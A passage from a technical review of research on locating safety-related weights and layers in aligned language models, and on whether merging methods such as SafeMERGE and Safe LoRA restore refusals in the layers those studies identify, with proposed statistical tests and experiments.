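For SNIP's top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.29, so the core common to all ten runs makes up between 31% and 80% of each region. The lower limit applies if each selected weight outside the core was chosen by nine of the ten runs, and the upper limit if each was chosen by only one. Ten random selections of 1% would have essentially nothing in common. "Low to moderate overlap" fairly describes the IoU, but regions with that level of IoU can still share a substantial core.

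Removing utility items lowered the IoU from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is stronger evidence against a safety region. If those items were spread evenly between the shared and unshared parts, the IoU would have stayed roughly the same. Much of what the runs shared was therefore general-purpose, needed for understanding any request, harmful or not. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that the main directions of alignment training amplify useful and harmful learning alike.

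NLSR's IoU of 0.01 on Mistral-7B may exaggerate the disagreement. NLSR trains new LoRA matrices A and B for each dataset, and many different pairs have the same product. Two runs could learn nearly the same weight update and still have the largest entries of A and B in different positions.

### The effect of the prompts

Li and colleagues also measured how agreement changes as datasets are added. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the ninth new sample last lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The nine new samples came from one collection and had nearly identical average meaning, while the original set was slightly different. Testing a method on repeated samples from one source can therefore make its results look more reliable than they are.

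To test this more directly, they built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the regions found for two topics were more similar when the topics were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results are based on five topics, or ten pairs, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. But they suggest that these methods partly locate what a model uses to process a topic, as well as what makes it refuse.

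Li and colleagues' datasets were also small, with 128 prompts for SNIP and Wanda and 200 for SafeNeuron. Some weights near the cutoff will move in or out of the region by chance, so regions found with larger datasets might agree better.

The test compares individual weights and neurons, so it doesn't show whether the methods would agree on layers. Two runs could select completely different weights in the same few layers and have an IoU of zero. Only the *Safety Layers* method locates safety in whole layers, and it failed in a different way.

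### Why the layer ranges didn't reproduce

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of hidden states on the original four models, using the original harmful questions and nine other sets. Each time, the gap between normal and harmful prompts opened and levelled off at nearly the same layers.

The replication attempt did not reproduce the step that turns this zone into an exact range of layers. The original code for identifying refusals wasn't available, so the attempt used two substitutes, a search for typical refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge. Neither gave the refusal count originally reported for the unmodified Llama-2. For Llama-3, the refusal counts differed in size from the original ones. For Phi-3, the count was lowest when the range extended to what appears to be the last layer, not layer 15.

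Poor judging is an unlikely cause. GPT-4's judgments of 100 replies per model closely matched those of one of the researchers, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The original team may have used different settings that its published description doesn't mention, but this is hard to check without the code.

A further test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on matching the original counts. Li and colleagues drew two new sets of 731 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and ran the search on these and the original set, using the same judge. If the safety layers are a fixed property of the model, refusals should peak at the same layer each time. The peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama-2, and at 13, 16 and 28 for Llama-3. Gemma's curve on the original prompts was too smooth to give a clear boundary, and Phi-3 had no clear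 minimum on the new ones.

One of the Llama-3 peaks is next to the original boundary at layer 12, so the published range may be right for some prompts, but the procedure doesn't identify a unique range. A rise in refusals also needn't mean that the added layer carries safety, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes everything the layer does and alters the inputs to every later layer.

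### Different questions and real conflicts

Much of the disagreement about depth disappears once we separate the questions that the experiments answer.

| Question | Evidence | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Where do harmful and normal prompts begin to differ? | Hidden states | Middle layers, often before the halfway point |
| Where is the coming reply easiest to predict? | Autoencoder features | Last third of the network |
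| Which weights bring refusals with them? | Transplantation | Many MLP blocks acting together, with layers 8–11 slightly ahead |
| What stops refusals when it is missing? | Pruning | Scattered weights, early layers or an attention head, depending on what researchers remove |

All four answers can be true of one model. Early layers might process the request, middle layers might detect that it is harmful, and later layers might turn that into a refusal. Removing an early layer would then disrupt refusal even though most of the process happens in later layers. Disabling one attention head can do great damage even though copying every attention module into an unaligned model restores few refusals, because the head may pass on information that only an aligned MLP can use.

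Other disagreements are harder to explain. Freezing critical parts protected safety in Li and Kim's experiments and in *Safety Layers*, but not in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The boundaries of the safety layers move when the harmless prompts change. Zong and colleagues treated their two model pairs the same way, but the half of the network that carries more refusals differed between them.

The best-supported location for safety is the middle layers where harmful prompts become distinguishable from harmless ones, since an independent team replicated this with new prompts on all four models. But distinguishing harmful prompts and refusing them are separate abilities. A fine-tuned model's middle layers might still distinguish harmful prompts even if the model answers them, and repairing those layers would then do little.

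The RealSafe pair offers a way to separate the two. Running the hidden-state comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which answers the harmful prompts that RealSafe refuses, would show whether its hidden states already differ between harmful and normal prompts. If they do, safety training mainly taught RealSafe to act on an existing difference, and the layers where that difference appears are a poor guide to where the refusals came from.

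## Do the merged layers match the layers that carry safety?

Neither of the two main papers gives enough information to tell whether the merged layers match the layers that carry safety. Djuhera and colleagues report how many modules SafeMERGE merges in each model, but not which ones. Hsu and colleagues plot the similarity score of every module for one Llama-2 model fine-tuned on dialogue summaries with harmful examples mixed in, and mark the seven modules that Safe LoRA repaired. Their text doesn't list the positions of those modules or relate them to research on safety localization.

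It is also unclear whether the selection changes with the fine-tuning data. Djuhera and colleagues give one total per model, although they fine-tuned each model on several tasks. Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on summaries without harmful examples and again repaired seven modules, which lowered harmfulness from 1.27 to 1.06 on their five-point scale. They don't say whether these were the same seven. If they were, the selection score would seem to depend more on the model than on the damage from fine-tuning.

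Both papers link to public code, so anyone with the base weights, the aligned weights and a finished LoRA adapter could list the flagged modules without further training.

### What related methods suggest

In the best evidence so far, Ao and colleagues found that the cosine score mainly selected modules in the first and last layers of a 32-layer model. Those layers look like a poor match for layers 8–11, the block that did best when Zong and colleagues transplanted weights, and for layers 6–14, the range that *Safety Layers* reports for Llama-2.

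The mismatch could still be due to chance. Ao and colleagues chose ten of 128 modules, and 16 modules lie in layers 8–11. Ten modules picked at random would miss all 16 about 25% of the time. They would miss all 36 modules in layers 6–14 only 3% of the time. But "mainly" allows for an exception, and a random choice would include at most one of the 36 about 17% of the time.

Two other repair methods give conflicting evidence about layers 8–11. NLSR also selected more modules near the two ends, even though restoring layers 8–11 reduced harmful replies the most. A method's selection rule can therefore miss the layers where its repair works best. The memory-saving version of EnchTable, however, worked well without changing layers 8–11.

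### Why only depth can be compared

Djuhera et al. and Hsu et al. apply LoRA only to q_proj and v_proj, so their methods can select only those modules. In the transplantation experiments, most refusals transferred with the MLP weights. The merging and transplantation results therefore concern different modules, and we can compare only the depths of the layers involved.

LoRA training on only q_proj and v_proj leaves most of the weights that carry refusals unchanged, because every MLP weight stays identical to the aligned model's. Fine-tuning must therefore have weakened refusals by changing what attention passes to the MLP. A merge that alters only q_proj and v_proj can restore refusals by bringing the MLP's inputs closer to what they were before fine-tuning.

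This makes an exact match in depth less likely, even if the similarity score works. An attention update affects the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. If the MLP modules in layers 8–11 are especially important for refusal, the damaging attention updates could be anywhere from the first layer to layer 11. In a 32-layer model, that range contains 24 of the 64 candidate modules, compared with eight in layers 8–11 alone.

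There is also no breakdown of attention's role by depth to compare with the merged layers. Zong and colleagues transplanted the MLP modules in blocks of four layers, but they transplanted the attention modules only all at once or together with the MLP modules of the same layers. Testing the attention modules in smaller groups would be difficult in their set-up, because even transplanting all of them transferred few refusals.

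Hsu and colleagues did test one model whose MLP had changed, a Llama-2 with all its weights fine-tuned on purely harmful data. But they used the same settings as in their LoRA experiment on that data, where they repaired every module. The test therefore doesn't show whether selecting modules by score would favor the MLP or attention.

### Carrying safety, losing it and restoring it

The layer that carries safety is easy to confuse with the layer that fine-tuning disturbed and the layer where a repair works. A toy network shows that these can be three different layers.

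Suppose a network has three layers, and each multiplies its input by one number. The input is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and the model refuses if the output is above 1.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Output for a harmful prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Answers |
| Aligned | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Answers |
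| Safe | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | Refuses |

Layer 2 carries safety, because copying it from the aligned model into the base model produces refusals, and copying either of the other layers does not. Fine-tuning disturbed only layer 1.

We now merge the fine-tuned model with the safe model, one layer at a time, at α = 0.8. Merging only layer 1 changes it to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, which gives an output of 0.88, so the model still answers. Merging only layer 2 changes nothing, because both models have the same number there. Merging only layer 3 changes it to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, which gives an output of 1.2, so the model refuses. Harmless prompts always give an output of 0, so this repair causes no unwanted refusals.

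The answer to the third question also depends on merge strength. At α = 0.5, merging layer 1 alone gives an output of 1.3, which is enough to restore the refusal. Testing for safety by deleting layers would suggest that all three are essential, since setting any one of them to zero stops the aligned model from refusing.

In this network, a score that selected layer 2 would match the transplantation result exactly, but merging that layer would repair nothing. A score that selected layer 3 would miss both the layer that carries safety and the one that fine-tuning disturbed, yet the merge would work. So whether the merged layers match the localized ones doesn't establish whether the selection is good.

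A mismatch would count against the explanation that SafeMERGE works by repairing the layers where refusals are stored. But Djuhera and colleagues describe the merged layers as the ones that "underwent safety degradation", which is a different claim, about where fine-tuning did harm.

One could test their claim more directly by adding a single module's fine-tuning update to the aligned model and counting how many refusals disappear. One could also remove a single module's update from the fine-tuned model and count how many refusals return. Both tests are worth doing because the counts can differ if several updates cause the damage together. If the similarity score detects damage, the modules with the lowest scores should show the largest effects.

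### A precedent from editing facts

Researchers who edit facts in language models have found that localization can be a poor guide to where an edit will work. To find where a model stores a fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer returns. The results pointed to MLP modules in the middle layers, and researchers relied partly on these results to choose which layers to edit.

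Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers identified by causal tracing were the best ones to edit. They found that tracing results didn't help them choose which MLP layer to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested that the fact wasn't stored. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success in one variant, but even there, the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

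Later results are mixed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that well-optimised edits at random places in a model could work as well as aligning the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more favourable to localization. It reports that, for removing facts, edits to the components that look them up were harder to reverse and had fewer side effects than edits placed by other methods.

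Localization may be more useful for merging than it was for editing facts, because transplantation and merging both take weights from a safer model, whereas causal tracing restores activations and an edit changes weights. But Zong and colleagues put the weights into a model that had never learned to refuse those prompts, while SafeMERGE puts them into one that still has most of its safety training. The weights that create refusals in the first case aren't necessarily the ones that restore them in the second.

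The result of Hase and colleagues also suggests that if some layers are better places to intervene, whichever fact is being edited or fine-tune is being merged, a fixed list of modules found by trial and error could do better than either a similarity score or a localization study.

### How much overlap is chance?

If six of the 28 modules that SafeMERGE merges in Llama-2 were in layers 8–11, that would be only weak evidence that the merged layers match the layers that carry safety. Those four layers contain eight of the 64 candidates, a query and a value projection in each layer. SafeMERGE merges so many of the candidates that a random choice of 28 would often include nearly as many from those layers.

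If 28 modules are chosen at random, an average of 28 × 8/64 = 3.5 fall in layers 8–11. The probability that exactly k do is

C(8, k) × C(56, 28 − k) / C(64, 28)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Adding up the terms gives a 6% chance of six or more and a 1% chance of seven or more. Six would therefore be weak evidence of a match, and seven would be fairly strong evidence if the modules were independent of one another.

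The same calculation works for other selections. The last column gives the smallest overlap that a random choice would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Selection | Target layers | Average overlap by chance | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE, Llama-2, 28 of 64 | 8–11 | 3.5 of 8 | 7 (1.0%) |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1, 29 of 64 | 8–11 | 3.6 of 8 | 7 (1.3%) |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen-2, 34 of 56 | 8–11 | 4.9 of 8 | 8 (1.3%) |
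| SafeMERGE, Llama-2, 28 of 64 | 6–14 | 7.9 of 18 | 12 (2.1%) |
| SafeMERGE, eight lowest scores of 64 | 8–11 | 1.0 of 8 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2, 7 of 64 | 8–11 | 0.9 of 8 | 3 (3.6%) |

SafeMERGE merges most of the network in Qwen-2, so only a complete overlap with the safety layers would be surprising. The eight lowest-scoring modules are a better test, because a random set of eight would rarely include four or more from layers 8–11.

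Llama-3.1 suits the comparison better than Llama-2 because Zong and colleagues' evidence for layers 8–11 comes from one pair of models built on Llama-3.1-8B and another with the Qwen2 architecture. *Safety Layers* gives a range of layers for Llama-2 itself, but that range moved when Li and colleagues changed the prompts.

Whoever runs the test should also choose the target layers beforehand. With three unrelated targets and a 5% significance threshold for each, there is a 14% chance that at least one appears to match.

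### Neighbouring layers are not independent

These probabilities assume that modules are flagged independently, but neighbouring layers in a real network often resemble each other. If alignment training changed layers 8 and 9 in similar ways, their similarity scores will tend to be close, because the score depends heavily on the shape of the alignment difference V. Flagged modules will then occur in runs of consecutive layers, and a run can cover the whole target by luck.

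As an extreme case, suppose the 28 flagged modules are the query and value projections of 14 consecutive layers. The run is equally likely to start at any of the 32 layers and wraps from the last layer to the first. It covers all of layers 8–11 from 11 of those starting points, so the chance of a complete overlap is 34%, compared with 0.07% under the formula for independent modules. Real selections are unlikely to form a single run, so the true chance should lie between these figures.

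To correct for this, one can shift the observed pattern along the network:

1. Record which query and value projections the method flagged in each layer.
2. Count how many fall in the target layers.
3. Move the whole pattern one layer deeper, with the last layer's flags wrapping round to the first, and count again.
4. Repeat until the pattern returns to its original position.
5. Compare the original count with all 32 counts.

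Shifting keeps the runs intact and changes only their position. If the original position alone gives the highest count, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is the strongest result a single 32-layer model can give. Testing more fine-tunes of the same model would add little because they all share the same V, so convincing evidence would have to come from several model families.

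The correction assumes that a run could appear anywhere, but the first and last layers of a transformer often behave differently from the rest. If the similarity score is biased towards these layers for reasons unrelated to safety, the pattern could miss the middle layers, and this would not be evidence about damage. Scoring random updates of the same rank would test for this bias.

### Undoing a merge layer by layer

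The layer-blocking test in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* comes closer to measuring where a merge restores safety than overlap does, because it changes the merged model and looks at the result, while overlap compares two lists of modules. The test uses a general merging method that copies selected weights from a second model into a base model. For each weight, the method multiplies the size of the difference between the two models by an estimate of how much the weight affects a probability distribution computed from the weights, and it copies the weight only if the product is unusually high.

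The paper's main safety experiment merged a model specialised in reasoning with one specialised in safety, both with 32 billion weights. The merged model scored higher than either on all seven safety benchmarks. The layer-blocking test undoes a merge in selected layers and measures the change in scores on S-Eval, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

Most of the layers contributed to safety, some much more than others, but in a few cases undoing the merge made the model slightly safer. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from many layers rather than a single component.

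This is evidence against the idea that a merge restores safety only through a narrow block such as layers 8–11. But the method's design favours a result spread across layers, because its default settings change a small share of the weights in every layer (5–15%, according to the paper). SafeMERGE, by contrast, leaves more than half of the adapted modules in Llama-2 unchanged.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. The paper attributes the few slight improvements to noise, but noise of that size could also produce slight falls. The larger falls are more informative, but the accompanying text doesn't list the layers where they occurred, so they can't be compared with the ranges from localization studies.

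The test also measures what each layer adds when all the others are already merged. A layer that would restore many refusals if merged alone can add little here if the other layers have the same effect. The reverse is also possible, since some of the blocks that Zong and colleagues transplanted had little effect alone but a large one alongside others.

The same test on SafeMERGE's Llama-2 model would require 28 evaluations, each with one merged module restored to its fine-tuned update. If safety dropped in only a few of them, SafeMERGE could merge fewer modules and preserve more of the task update.

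### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test is to merge equal-sized sets of modules, chosen in different ways, and compare the results. The safe model and the mixing weight α should stay fixed so that only the choice of modules varies.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct are good candidates, since SafeMERGE has results for both and the transplantation evidence comes from similar models. Each could be fine-tuned on maths, on biomedical questions, and on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples. Training each model twice on each dataset, with different random seeds, would give 12 fine-tuned models.

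For each one, the experiment would merge sets of eight modules, always four query and four value projections:

- the modules with the lowest similarity scores;
- the modules with the lowest scores for random updates, which are the same for every fine-tune of a model;
- the modules in layers 8–11;
- the modules whose updates remove the most refusals when added one at a time to the aligned model;
- 20 random sets, also the same for every fine-tune of a model.

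Sets of eight modules are better than sets of 28 because they stay distinct. Two sets of 28 drawn from the 64 modules would share about 12 on average, which would make any difference between them hard to see.

This makes 24 merged models per fine-tune, or 288 in total. Running DirectHarm's 400 prompts on each would produce about 115,000 replies to judge. Finding the most damaging updates would take another 64 tests for each Llama fine-tune and 56 for each Qwen fine-tune, or 720 in all. The experiment should also measure task accuracy and refusals of harmless prompts. It should record how much of the task update each set replaces, since merging the modules with the largest updates changes the model more.

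If the lowest-scoring modules do better than the random sets, the similarity score has some value. If the modules chosen with random updates do equally well, the score's value comes from the alignment difference V, and there is no need to score each fine-tune. If layers 8–11 do best, a localization study could replace the score. If the modules with the most damaging updates do best, damage is the right criterion for selection, and the remaining question is how well SafeMERGE's score detects it. If none of these sets beats the random ones, selection helps only because fewer modules are merged.

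Using the same random sets for every fine-tune also tests whether location matters even if neither the score nor localization predicts the right layers, a possibility raised by Hase and colleagues' results. Location matters if one random set is consistently among the safest across all six fine-tunes of a model.

The 12 fine-tunes wouldn't be 12 independent tests, because the modules selected using the score may be nearly the same for every fine-tune of a given model. Averaging the six results for each model and ranking the sets once per model would be safer. If the score were no better than random selection, its sets would then have only a 1 in 441 chance of beating all 20 random sets in both models.

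A second version of the experiment should also apply LoRA to the MLP modules. Fine-tuning could then disturb the weights that accounted for most of the refusals in the transplantation tests, and the score could select them. Each set should contain about the same number of weights, because MLP matrices are larger than attention matrices, so using equal numbers of modules would give the MLP an advantage.
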